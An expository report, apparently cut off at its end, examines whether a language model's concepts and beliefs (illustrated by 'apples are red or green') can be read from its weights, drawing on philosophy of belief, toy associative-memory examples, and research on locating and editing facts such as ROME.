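# Can a Neural Network's Concepts Be Read Without Querying It?

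## What it means to find "apples are red or green" in a network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by repeated multiplication and addition. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, not on rules that a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm runs the network on one example after another, measures the error in each output and shifts every adjustable number slightly to reduce it. The result can be a language model that completes "Granny Smith apples are" with "green", although no line of its code mentions fruit. The model's file contains millions or billions of decimals and no sentences.

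Interpretability research tries to explain neural networks in terms people can follow. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) divides it into behavioural work, which studies inputs and outputs, and mechanistic work, which studies what happens between them. Asking whether anyone can read a network's concepts without querying it amounts to asking how far mechanistic work can get without behavioural evidence. The belief that apples are red or green is a convenient test case. It is short and familiar, and it can be several different beliefs depending on how one interprets "or".

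### Following "apple" through a small transformer

Most language models are transformers, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains plainly. A network with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, the numbers set by training. Its vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each input token into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers.

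Suppose the input is "The colour of an apple is", and suppose that every word is one token. The network first looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a table of weights with one row per vocabulary entry. The row for "apple" is the same whether the text is about cider or laptops. (The network also adds a vector that marks the position in the sentence.) Twelve layers then revise the six vectors, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes a weighted combination of what stands at that position and the earlier ones, in proportions that depend on the tokens themselves. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Leaving out some scaling and constant terms, it changes a vector $x$ into

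$$x + W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of weights and $f$ is a simple function that pushes negative entries to roughly zero.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix supplies one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The network scores every token by multiplying $u_t$ with the final vector $x$, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

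$$P(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot x}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot x}}.$$

This $x$ is the vector at "is", the last position, not the one at "apple". The network's information about apples can make "red" and "green" more likely only if attention carries it to that position.

Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. This six-token input produces about 55,000 of them, counting only each layer's output. The next sentence will produce different activations, but the weights will stay the same. The embedding row for "apple" is a stored weight that also becomes the starting point for the activations when the word appears in the input.

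### Concepts and the proposition that joins them

In this literature, a concept is a representation of a category or property, such as apple or red. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must become active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must change what the model can do with the concept. For example, a pattern of activation would represent red if it appeared whenever a text concerned red things and removing it left the network unable to use redness in its predictions.

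Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. He thinks that for a network, having the meaning includes capturing some inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal, has four legs and usually has fur. For apples, these relations include coming in red and green. So a network with a rich enough concept of apple already has part of what "apples are red or green" expresses, and the distinction between concept and proposition is less sharp than it may seem.

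"Apples are red or green" is a proposition, which is true or false, unlike the concept *apple*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes propositions as whatever sentences express, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. So searching a network for the belief about apples does not mean searching for a string of English. Finding the concepts in the proposition is not enough either. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, *apple*, *red* and *green* would all be active for "apples are red or green", for "no apple is red or green" and for "the green apple lay on a red cloth". Even finding the complete proposition would not show that the system believes it, since a system can also represent a proposition as a supposition or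 a goal.

A network also may not build its propositions out of separable concepts. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical organism with one internal state for P and another for P-and-Q, where the two states share nothing except what they indicate about the world. If a network stored apple colour this way, finding "red" and "apple" in it would not help us find the belief. The usual reply, which Jerry Fodor made about human thought, is that thinkers can recombine what they think. Anyone who can think that dogs are insipid and cats are resplendent can also think that dogs are resplendent and cats are insipid, and unstructured states give no reason to expect this. That is a good reason to look for parts, but how a particular network stores a particular fact is still an empirical question.

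### Standing beliefs and passing judgements

Chalmers proposes a way to discuss a language model's beliefs without settling the dispute over whether it has beliefs in the full human sense. He uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for states that play the same explanatory role as beliefs or goals but don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's representation of the temperature as 60 degrees. In this weaker sense, a network can believe something about apples.

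Such a belief can be active or idle, which philosophers call occurrent or dispositional. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep, so that belief is dispositional. When someone actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, the judgment is occurrent. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. A network at rest has only its weights, so if it believes that apples are red or green, the belief must be in them.

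The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief divides idle beliefs into two kinds. A standing belief is one that the believer has stored. A tacit belief is one that the believer has never considered but would accept at once, such as that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. On a common view, having a tacit belief means only that it follows easily from things the person does believe. In a network, "apples are red or green" could be a standing belief, stored in its own place in the weights, or a tacit one, derivable from other facts that are stored that way.

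Activations also carry information from the text a network has just processed. Chalmers describes an experiment by Belinda Li and colleagues on a network that processed sentences about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest". Using the activations, a small trained classifier could identify whether the chest contained the key. The researchers did find a proposition in the network, but it came from the input. To find out whether a network learned in training that apples are red or green, an inspector has to leave the colours out of the prompt.

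Some philosophers deny that a belief needs a stored item. Dispositionalists hold that believing there is beer in the fridge means being disposed to act, speak and infer accordingly. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, notes that the list of such dispositions can continue indefinitely. On this view, for a network to believe that apples are red or green, its weights must produce the matching pattern of dispositions, but no part of the weights has to correspond to that sentence.

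### Three readings of "red or green"

In logic, "apples are red or green" means that every apple is red or is green. A yellow apple would make it false, but it would still be true if every apple were red. A network that held the belief in this form would treat a yellow apple as a counterexample. If it were told that a hidden apple was not red, it would conclude that the apple was green. This inference separates a real belief in the disjunction from one that merely follows from "apples are red". Someone who believes only that apples are red has no reason to choose green over blue when they learn that an apple isn't red.

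A unit that responds to both red things and green things is the wrong place to look for the disjunction. Millière and Buckner describe the classic difficulty with a frog whose neural state fires in response to flies and sometimes bees. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means "fly or bee" and the frog is never wrong. Most theories avoid this by asking what the state has the function of detecting. A similar problem arises in networks. Räz cites neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, perhaps because the network has limited capacity. Such a neuron is no reason to credit the network with the thought that something is a cat or a car.

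Most people who say that apples are red or green mean that some varieties are red and others are green. The "or" here functions as "and", and the claim allows exceptions such as the yellow Golden Delicious. To represent this meaning, a network needs to link apple to both colours and sort the colours by variety, so that "Granny Smith" brings up green and "Red Delicious" brings up red. It should also not infer from "apples are red or green" that each apple could be either colour, which is false of a Granny Smith.

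The sentence can also describe a probability distribution, in which a given apple is red with one probability, green with another, and something else with the remaining probability. This reading seems closest to what training produces. Freiesleben argues that successful networks approximate the best possible predictor for their task, and that this predictor derives from the conditional probability of the target given the input. In a language model, though, the target is a word, so the probabilities describe how sentences continue. Suppose that after "The apple was" the network gives 6 per cent to "red", 3 per cent to "green", and most of the rest to "a", "not" and "ripe". Writers may mention a colour because it is unusual, and "not" may precede "red". Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that there is no reliable way to infer a credence, or degree of belief in a proposition,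 from a token's probability. To fit the probabilistic reading, a network would at least have to keep the ratio of red to green steady when the wording changed, and shift it when the text named a variety of apple.

The Stanford entry contrasts sentence-like representations with map-like ones. A sentence can mention "some lakes east of the mountain" without giving their number, which is hard to do on a map. A network that stored apple colour as a region in a space of colours, or as graded links from one word to several others, might pass every test above without containing anything that corresponded to "or".

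### Why a list of stored sentences could not be complete

Chalmers, whose long-term aim is a system that logs another system's attitudes, sees an obstacle to listing everything a network believes. If a system believes p, it arguably has a dispositional belief in p-or-q for every q. A network that believes apples are red would then also believe that apples are red or green, that apples are red or Paris is in Peru, and so on without end. The small transformer's 124 million weights, at 32 bits each, total about four billion bits, too few to store each of these beliefs separately. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes or the most significant ones, or searching for attitudes that meet some criterion.

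Failing to find an entry for "apples are red or green" is poor evidence that the network lacks the belief, since it may compute the disjunction on demand. Finding "apples are red" yields the disjunction only in the trivial sense that any statement entails "that statement or another", which requires no knowledge of green apples.

The mechanism behind a network's belief also matters. Suppose one network has a separate entry for "apples are red or green", while another has an entry for "apples are red" and general machinery for handling "or". Both label the sentence true. If an engineer changes "apples are red" to "apples are blue", the network with the separate entry still labels the sentence true, but the other doesn't. A list of beliefs would have been the same for both networks, so distinguishing them requires what Chalmers calls mechanism logging, a record of the machinery behind each attitude.

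### Four degrees of access

"Without querying it" can cover very different amounts of contact with the network.

| Access | What runs | What the inspector reads | Applied to apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static reading | Nothing | The weights, and arithmetic on them | Compare the embedding rows for "apple" and "red" |
| Partial execution | One component, on a chosen vector | That component's result | Put the embedding of "apple" through one feed-forward block and see which words it favours |
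| Recorded run | The network, on an input | The activations, with or without the output | Run "The colour of an apple is" and examine the vector at "apple" halfway up |
| Behavioural query | The network, on an input | The output | Ask what colour apples are |

The line between static reading and partial execution is partly a convention. If a component only multiplies by a matrix, the matrix already contains its response to every possible vector, and applying it to "apple" just reads out one of them. But the function $f$ in the feed-forward part is nonlinear, so the block's responses to two vectors don't determine its response to their sum. Someone has to choose a vector and compute the response.

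Not querying a network can mean not reading its output (the narrow sense) or not running any input through it (the broad sense). Static reading meets both standards, and a behavioural query meets neither. A recorded run meets only the narrow standard, so the answer to this report's question can depend on the definition. The researchers who found the key in the chest did not need an answer from the network, but they did need to run the sentence through it. Partial execution also leaves the output unread, but whether it counts as running an input is debatable, because a word's vector passes through only a fragment of the network.

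How much an inspector had to know beforehand also matters. Chalmers criticises several methods for working only on propositions that the researcher names in advance, and Räz makes a similar complaint about concepts. Network dissection, for example, matches neurons against a fixed list of image labels, so it cannot find a concept missing from the list. It found an airplane detector in a network that had learned to recognise airfields and hangars, but the neuron may respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. A method that finds "apples are red or green" unprompted does more than one that confirms it for somebody who typed it in. We should therefore judge any method by whether it could reveal the proposition to someone who did not already suspect it, and by how much of the network had to run for that.

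Finding a candidate and confirming it may require different degrees of access to the network. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief-like states: they should mostly be true, they should cohere with one another, the system should have them across different domains, and it should use them to produce its output. Arithmetic on the weights might reveal a link between "apple" and "green" without any input. But showing that the network uses the link usually means altering it and observing how the output changes, which is a behavioural query.

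## How a fact is stored in weights, and whether it has a place of its own

Whatever a network learned about apples in training must be in its weights, but the weights could store it in more than one way. A few weights could store the colour of apples and nothing else, the way one line of an address book holds a phone number. An inspector would then only have to find those weights. Or every weight could store a little of the fact, mixed with a little of everything else the network learned, in which case there may be no separate place to find.

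One matrix and three fruits are enough to show both outcomes. The matrix serves as an associative memory, which returns a stored value when given the matching key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) credits Anderson (1972) and Kohonen (1972) with observing that any matrix can work this way.

### A memory for three fruits

Give each fruit a key, such as its embedding, and a value that lists how strongly the fruit goes with red, green and yellow, in that order. Apple has (0.6, 0.4, 0), banana (0, 0, 1) and lime (0, 1, 0). Apple's value follows the probabilistic reading of "red or green". To store a fruit, multiply its value $v$, written as a column, by its key $k$, written as a row. The result is a matrix $vk^\top$, and the memory is the sum of three of them:

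$$W = v_{\text{apple}}k_{\text{apple}}^\top + v_{\text{banana}}k_{\text{banana}}^\top + v_{\text{lime}}k_{\text{lime}}^\top.$$

To recall apple, multiply $W$ by apple's key:

$$Wk_{\text{apple}} = v_{\text{apple}}(k_{\text{apple}}\cdot k_{\text{apple}}) + v_{\text{banana}}(k_{\text{banana}}\cdot k_{\text{apple}}) + v_{\text{lime}}(k_{\text{lime}}\cdot k_{\text{apple}}).$$

Each dot product in brackets measures how much two keys overlap. If the keys are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, apple's key has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, so the memory returns exactly (0.6, 0.4, 0).

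Take the keys (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) for apple, (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) for banana and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) for lime, which are orthonormal. The memory is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0.40 & 0.20\\ 0.60 & -0.40 & 0.80\\ -0.67 & 0.33 & 0.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

None of these nine numbers is the apple fact. The 0.60 in the green row is the sum of 0.27 from apple and 0.33 from lime, so its match with apple's 0.6 score for red is a coincidence. The top row comes from apple alone, but only because no other fruit in the memory is red, and recovering apple's 0.6 from it takes all three entries and the key.

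Yet anyone who knows the key can remove the apple fact by subtracting $v_{\text{apple}}k_{\text{apple}}^\top$ from the matrix. Apple's key then returns zeros, while banana's and lime's return what they did before. With the simpler keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), apple would have filled the first column by itself. The two matrices have quite different entries, but each returns the same values when given its own keys. So the fact's place in the orthonormal memory is a direction, and finding it from the entries requires the key.

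### Three keys in two dimensions

Large networks cannot give every item a perpendicular key. The smallest GPT-2 has room for only 768 directions at right angles, against about 50,000 tokens. The fruit memory can reproduce the squeeze with three keys of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Any two of them now have a dot product of −½, and apple's key returns

$$v_{\text{apple}} - \tfrac12 v_{\text{banana}} - \tfrac12 v_{\text{lime}} = (0.6,\,-0.1,\,-0.5).$$

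Red survives and green has gone. This is interference, the error that arises when several facts share the same weights or dimensions.

| Fruit | Stored value | Crowded memory returns | After subtracting apple's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, −0.1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Banana | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.3, −0.7, 1) | (0, −0.5, 1) |
| Lime | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.3, 0.8, −0.5) | (0, 1, −0.5) |

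The highest score is still right for every fruit, so someone who checked only the most likely colour would find no errors and miss the loss of green apples. Setting the negative numbers to zero, as the function $f$ in a transformer roughly does, would hide the damage further, because apple would then return (0.6, 0, 0), which looks like the record of a fruit that is only red.

Subtracting apple's term now also shifts the values retrieved for banana and lime, so an edit meant to change one fact changes three. The values for banana and lime happen to move closer to the stored ones, because the subtraction removes apple's interference.

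No amount of training could make this matrix return all three stored values. The three keys add up to zero, so the outputs of any matrix for those keys must also add up to zero, but the stored values add up to (0.6, 1.4, 1). Apple's output is always minus the sum of the other two, so nobody can change it without changing the output for banana or lime. Suppose an editor restores apple's green by adding $(0, 0.5, 0.5)\,k_{\text{apple}}^\top$ to the matrix. The matrix returns (0.6, 0.4, 0) for apple again, but lime's score for green drops from 0.8 to 0.55 and banana's score for yellow drops from 1 to 0.75.

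Different sets of values can produce the same crowded matrix. Adding 0.4 to the red score of every fruit before storing them, so that apple becomes (1, 0.4, 0), gives exactly the same matrix. Someone who had the weights and all three keys therefore could not tell which set of facts the memory was built to hold.

In the intermediate case, the keys overlap, but none is a linear combination of the others. A suitable matrix can then return all the values exactly, and an editor can change only apple's value by replacing $k_{\text{apple}}^\top$ in the correction with a vector perpendicular to the other keys. However, the editor needs to know the other keys to find that vector.

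### Two networks that differ by one proposition

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory worked like a neural network whose facts overlap in the weights, there would be no such things as beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston.

The argument depends on what they call propositional modularity, a set of assumptions they find in everyday talk about the mind. The first is that beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The second is that each belief has a content, and causes inferences and actions because of that content. The third is that a belief can be active on one occasion and inactive on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes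 that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would show that the butler is lying when he claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back by the train. When Clouseau draws that conclusion, people assume there is a fact about which belief he used.

To show a system without such states, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, on sixteen propositions, ten true ("Dogs have fur", "Fish have gills") and six false ("Cats have fins"). It had 16 input units, four hidden and one output. A string of sixteen ones and zeros encoded each proposition, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. They trained the network until its output exceeded 0.9 for every true proposition and fell below 0.1 for every false one. If each hidden and output unit has a bias, an adjustable constant, the network has 73 weights and biases in total. Nearly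 all of them affect every answer, and each helps with many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" was active or idle in a given computation.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a diagram of labelled concepts and links, the extra proposition would be an extra node. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the difference corresponded to fish having eggs. They added that networks trained on a few more or fewer propositions would differ just as much. All of these networks would store the information that dogs have fur, but they would share no feature, describable in terms of weights and units, that made this so.

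The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks, because training normally starts from random weights. Two networks trained on the same list would probably differ throughout their weights too. A fairer test would start from one trained network, change a single fact and see what else changed. Nobody could do that convincingly with a large language model until 2022.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if the best models of human memory spread their information widely, have hidden units that stand for nothing in particular, and are meant as accounts of thinking itself and not just of the brain's wiring, then beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether the best models would be like that, and noted that a reader who is certain that beliefs exist can treat the argument as a case against the networks. Whether or not human beliefs exist, the argument is relevant to inspecting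 a language model because it claims that a network can give the right answer about dogs or apples with no part of it holding that fact.

Ramsey and colleagues also considered other ways a network might store a fact. Some critics proposed that the belief is the pattern Network A's four hidden units take on when it processes "Dogs have fur". They replied that a belief lasts longer than any such pattern, which agrees with Chalmers's decision to look for standing beliefs in the weights. Other critics suggested that a network might store facts in a hidden code. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, and someone who knows the system can still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a network might have such a code and that finding one would seriously damage their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely.

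### The replies, tried on the fruit memory

Ramsey and colleagues infer that no proposition's representation plays a causal role in the computation, because the network has no discrete, identifiable part for each proposition. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that this does not follow, since a representation can be spread out and still play a causal role.

The orthonormal fruit memory supports her, because an editor can add or delete apple alone even though apple and lime share the whole green row. The question about Clouseau also has a definite answer in this memory. When apple's key comes in, the terms for banana and lime contribute exactly zero, so those facts are idle. Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), claimed a concrete counterexample of this kind to the idea that if the connections encoding one representation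 are active, every representation encoded in the same connections must be active too. Egan describes their model as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the connections.

If the axes of the fruit memory are turned to line up with the keys, apple has a column of its own. This partly supports a defender of the original argument who objects that the discrete part of such models isn't really spread out. But an inspector receives the weights in whatever axes training left them, and has to find the keys before any column appears. For the inspector, the fact is both spread out and discrete.

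Ramsey and colleagues are right about the crowded memory. The other two answers determine apple's answer, so nobody can add or remove the apple fact alone, and every term contributes to every answer. How much each stored fact contributed is also indeterminate, because different sets of stored values produce the same matrix. But Ramsey and colleagues were wrong to infer all this from each fact being spread across many weights. It depends on whether apple's key is independent of the other keys, and counting the weights a fact touches does not show whether it is.

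In *Radical Ascent* (1991), Andy Clark tried to explain how a belief can cause an action without being a separate part. On Stich's account of the paper, he proposed that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. So the first belief is a cause and the second isn't, however the brain stores them. The orthonormal memory passes this test, because deleting apple removes its answer and no other. For the crowded memory, "without the apple belief" has no single meaning. If we subtract apple's term, apple's key returns (0, −0.5, −0.5). If we instead rebuild the memory so that it returns exactly the right answers for banana and lime, ignoring apple, the same key returns (0, −1, −1).

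In *Do True Believers Exist?*, his reply in the same symposium, Stich raised a different problem. Suppose that Clouseau used his belief about the train and never thought of the hotel. Had he lacked the train belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the train belief would then not count as a cause, even though it was one. The same problem arises in a network with two copies of a fact. Suppose that two matrices each store apple's colour, and that the network adds their outputs and classifies a fruit as red whenever the total for red is above 0.3. Each copy contributes 0.6, for a total of 1.2, so apple is still classified as red if either copy is deleted. By the test, neither copy counts as a cause, although each supplied half the total. Stich's objection holds, so an inspector who deletes a component and sees no change has not shown that the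 component lacked the fact.

Other replies keep beliefs but stop looking for discrete parts of the network that correspond to them. A critic can concede that nobody can pick out symbols inside Network A and still deny that this discredits belief, since explanations by belief and by weights may complement each other. Clark argued in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good high-level description can group physically different mechanisms, even if it picks out no discrete state in any of them. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics although the chemical structure that realises it may have no special role in biochemistry.

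These replies may well save beliefs, but they offer little help to someone reading weights. If networks that know about apples have only their behavior in common, studying one doesn't show what to look for in another. Stich soon lost confidence in the larger conclusion, and in his answer to Clark he already suspected that "beliefs do not exist" has no determinate truth conditions. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark had by then dropped the assumption that everyday psychology needs beliefs to be straightforward causes. Stich also complains that philosophers on all sides, himself included, had been guessing without empirical evidence at what ordinary people assume.

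### Tracing and rewriting one fact

Researchers were later able to look for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented evidence that language models recall facts through localised computations that people can edit directly. They used one method to find the computations and another to change them.

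The first method, causal tracing, compares three kinds of run. In a normal run, a model asked for the city of the Space Needle assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher then adds random noise to the embeddings of the words that name the Needle, and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores the activation from the normal run at one position and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation was carrying the information. Repeating this for every position and layer produces a map, though in practice researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. The strongest effects in the feed-forward parts appeared in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. However, the map describes activations, and each point on it requires running the model and reading its output, so causal tracing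 combines an intervention with a behavioural query.

The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ in one feed-forward part as an associative memory. The key $k_*$ is the vector that reaches this matrix when the model processes the subject. To get the new value $v_*$, the method searches by gradual adjustment for an output of the matrix that makes the model give the new answer. It then adds a single outer product $\Delta$, chosen so that

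$$(W_{\text{out}} + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*.$$

ROME also uses statistics on the keys of many other subjects, gathered from a large body of text. These help because, as in the fruit memory, a correction can leave the other facts unchanged only if it takes their keys into account. The editor has to run the model to get the keys, rather than just inspect the weights, because the key for "Granny Smith" in a middle layer depends on everything the earlier layers have done.

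ROME's edits worked well by the standards of the time. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* compares editing methods on thousands of counterfactual statements, using GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). Ordinary retraining taught GPT-J the new statement every time, but the retrained model also gave wrong answers to nearly 90 per cent of prompts about similar subjects. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer to reworded prompts too, and its answers about similar subjects mostly stayed the same. The edits also generalised best near the layers that tracing had picked out, so Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood where the model stores facts as well as how.

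In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each one at several different layers. Edits were not most successful at the layers where tracing found the fact, which counts against the idea that editing succeeds by reaching the stored fact. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that only to 94.8. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 achieved on average 99 per cent of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. That figure stayed above 96 per cent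 at every layer tested except the last.

This can happen with two fruit memories in a row. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the running vector, so suppose the network returns $W_1k + W_2k$, with apple's colour in $W_1$ and nothing about apples in $W_2$. To turn apples yellow, an editor can leave $W_1$ untouched and add $(-0.6, -0.4, 1)\,k_{\text{apple}}^\top$ to $W_2$, which makes the total for apple (0, 0, 1). The old fact is still in $W_1$, but $W_2$ now cancels it. Hase and colleagues suggest this kind of overriding as a possible explanation and leave testing it to later work. They add that it would be surprising if true, because swapping a transformer's layers greatly damages its performance.

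Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that seemed more likely to depend on location, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. They do not think this discredits tracing, which in their view answers the different question of where the activations carry the information during a run. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion weights, so much larger models might behave differently. Still, their results mean that we cannot infer from a successful edit that the editor found the place where training had put the fact. A successful edit does show that the output for one fact can change while the outputs for others stay the same, which is a kind of functional discreteness and supports Forster and Saidel against the strongest form of the 1990 argument.

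A fact inserted by an editing method is easier to find than one the network learned in training. ROME's change is a single outer product. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify the edited layer, and uses the altered matrix to infer which relation was edited. Training doesn't leave such a distinct change, because it builds up each fact through many small changes that also serve other facts.

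### What became of the edited facts

For several years, researchers judged edits mainly by whether the model gave the new answer, still gave it when the question was reworded, and kept its unrelated answers the same. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews the harder tests that followed. Two of them, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, check whether the model also updates facts that depend on the edited one. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model's directions to it should change too. Another, QAEdit, showed that edits which succeed on the original prompt do worse when people ask natural questions, let the model answer freely, or make many edits in a row.

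*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) goes further and calls the field's progress illusory. It argues that the usual benchmarks leave out negation, so an edit can pass by tying a subject to an answer without changing what the model represents as true. If an edit makes a model complete "Apples are" with "blue", the model should also reject "Apples are not blue" and mark "Apples are blue" as true. Existing methods proved fragile on questions like these. This is to be expected of an associative memory, because the link between a key and a value does not encode "not" or "or".

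Damage to other facts grows with the number of edits. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026), three of five pairings of a model with an editing method fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after 1,000 successive edits. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and the usual check on neighbouring facts showed nothing unusual. One of the three was a Mistral model edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. A Qwen model edited with MEMIT still scored 0.605. The study ran MEMIT with fewer samples for its statistics than its designers recommend. *ALOE* (2026) found that two Llama models lost almost all their ROME and MEMIT edits when a standard set of counterfactuals was applied in a long stream. The edits held on Qwen3-8B, but with ROME at most a fifth of its out-of-scope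 answers stayed stable by the study's measure. Interference is a plausible cause, since each edit adds another outer product to weights that already hold many facts, but neither study isolates it from other causes.

### Facts stored with their subject

All of this work treats the feed-forward weights as the memory and the embedding as a key. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory in which the embedding itself carries the facts. For example, apple's embedding might be (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.7, 0.3), where the first three numbers are colour scores and the last two are scores for sweet and sour. When the prompt mentions colour, the feed-forward part lets the colour scores through and blocks the taste scores, and it does the reverse when the prompt mentions taste. The feed-forward weights then hold a general procedure for picking out the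 colour or taste of any input, and contain nothing about apples.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding of $6R\log N + 1$ numbers is enough for a network that must learn $R$ relations for each of $N$ subjects, with a feed-forward part whose width grows at the same rate. If the embeddings are random and fixed, as in earlier theories, the number of attention or feed-forward weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. The new scheme uses a similar total number of weights but moves the facts into the embedding table, where each subject already has a row.

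The proof shows only that such a solution exists, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts to see whether training produces one. The facts covered 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, each pairing subjects with answers at random. When the embeddings were trained, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall, but with frozen random embeddings, 16 relations required 512. In the networks with trained embeddings, a separate linear map for each relation could recover the answers from the subject's embedding almost perfectly. When the researchers altered the part of a representation that encoded one relation, the network's answers for that relation changed to match, and its other answers mostly stayed the same.

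In a further test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, invented a new set of facts and calculated embeddings that would encode them. The frozen feed-forward part retrieved many of the new facts, which a lookup table for the old facts could not have done.

These small networks come close to the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues had conceded was possible. One can change a subject's answer for one relation and leave its other answers almost unchanged. Each component has readable content. A question about one relation activates that relation's component and leaves the others idle, a distinction that Ramsey and colleagues said made no sense for Network A. These results do not prove that Network A had such a code. Its designers fixed the input for "dogs" by hand, so it is more like the version with frozen embeddings, where the researchers could read nothing about the facts from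 the subject's embedding.

Interference also takes a different form in the geometric scheme. In the crowded fruit memory, apple picks up the colours of banana and lime, whereas with too few dimensions, apple's own properties should get mixed up, so that a question about its colour might get the answer "sweet". Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks with too few dimensions for 16 relations and classified their mistakes. Between 78 and 84 per cent were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, against 0.37 per cent expected by chance. Networks with frozen embeddings and the same overall accuracy made far fewer errors of this type. So a network's mistakes can be a clue to how it stores facts, although collecting them requires querying the network.

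Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether real models show the predicted structure, using five models from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Phi-4. They recorded the activations at the last token of a subject's name and trained a linear probe for each relation so that its output pointed towards the unembedding vector of the right answer. Each probe ranked every token in the vocabulary, and the score was the average of one divided by the right answer's rank, so always ranking it second would give 0.5. At the best layer, the average ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. Because a language model had compiled those facts, they repeated the test on T-REx, a collection based on Wikipedia and Wikidata. On only the facts that each model already knew, the probes for three models ranked the right answer first 53 to 55 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18 per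 cent of the time.

The score for people was already 0.44 at the bottom of the network, before any layer had run, so the embedding table alone holds part of the information. Some of that score may come from guesswork, since a surname can hint at a birthplace. The best scores came 50 to 80 per cent of the way up the network, so in a real model much of what the theory places in the embedding seems to build up during a run. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that their evidence from real models is only correlational. The probes find the answers in the activations, but nobody has yet shown that these models select them the way the small networks do. The theory also leaves out words with more than one meaning, such as "apple", which can mean a fruit or a company.

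## Reading concepts from the weights without any input

Reading apple's colours from the fruit memory requires knowing apple's key. A language model's file doesn't list its keys, but it contains two tables, the embedding and the unembedding, in which every entry has a word attached. Most attempts to read weights without running the network multiply some of the other weights by one of these tables and look at which words score highest.

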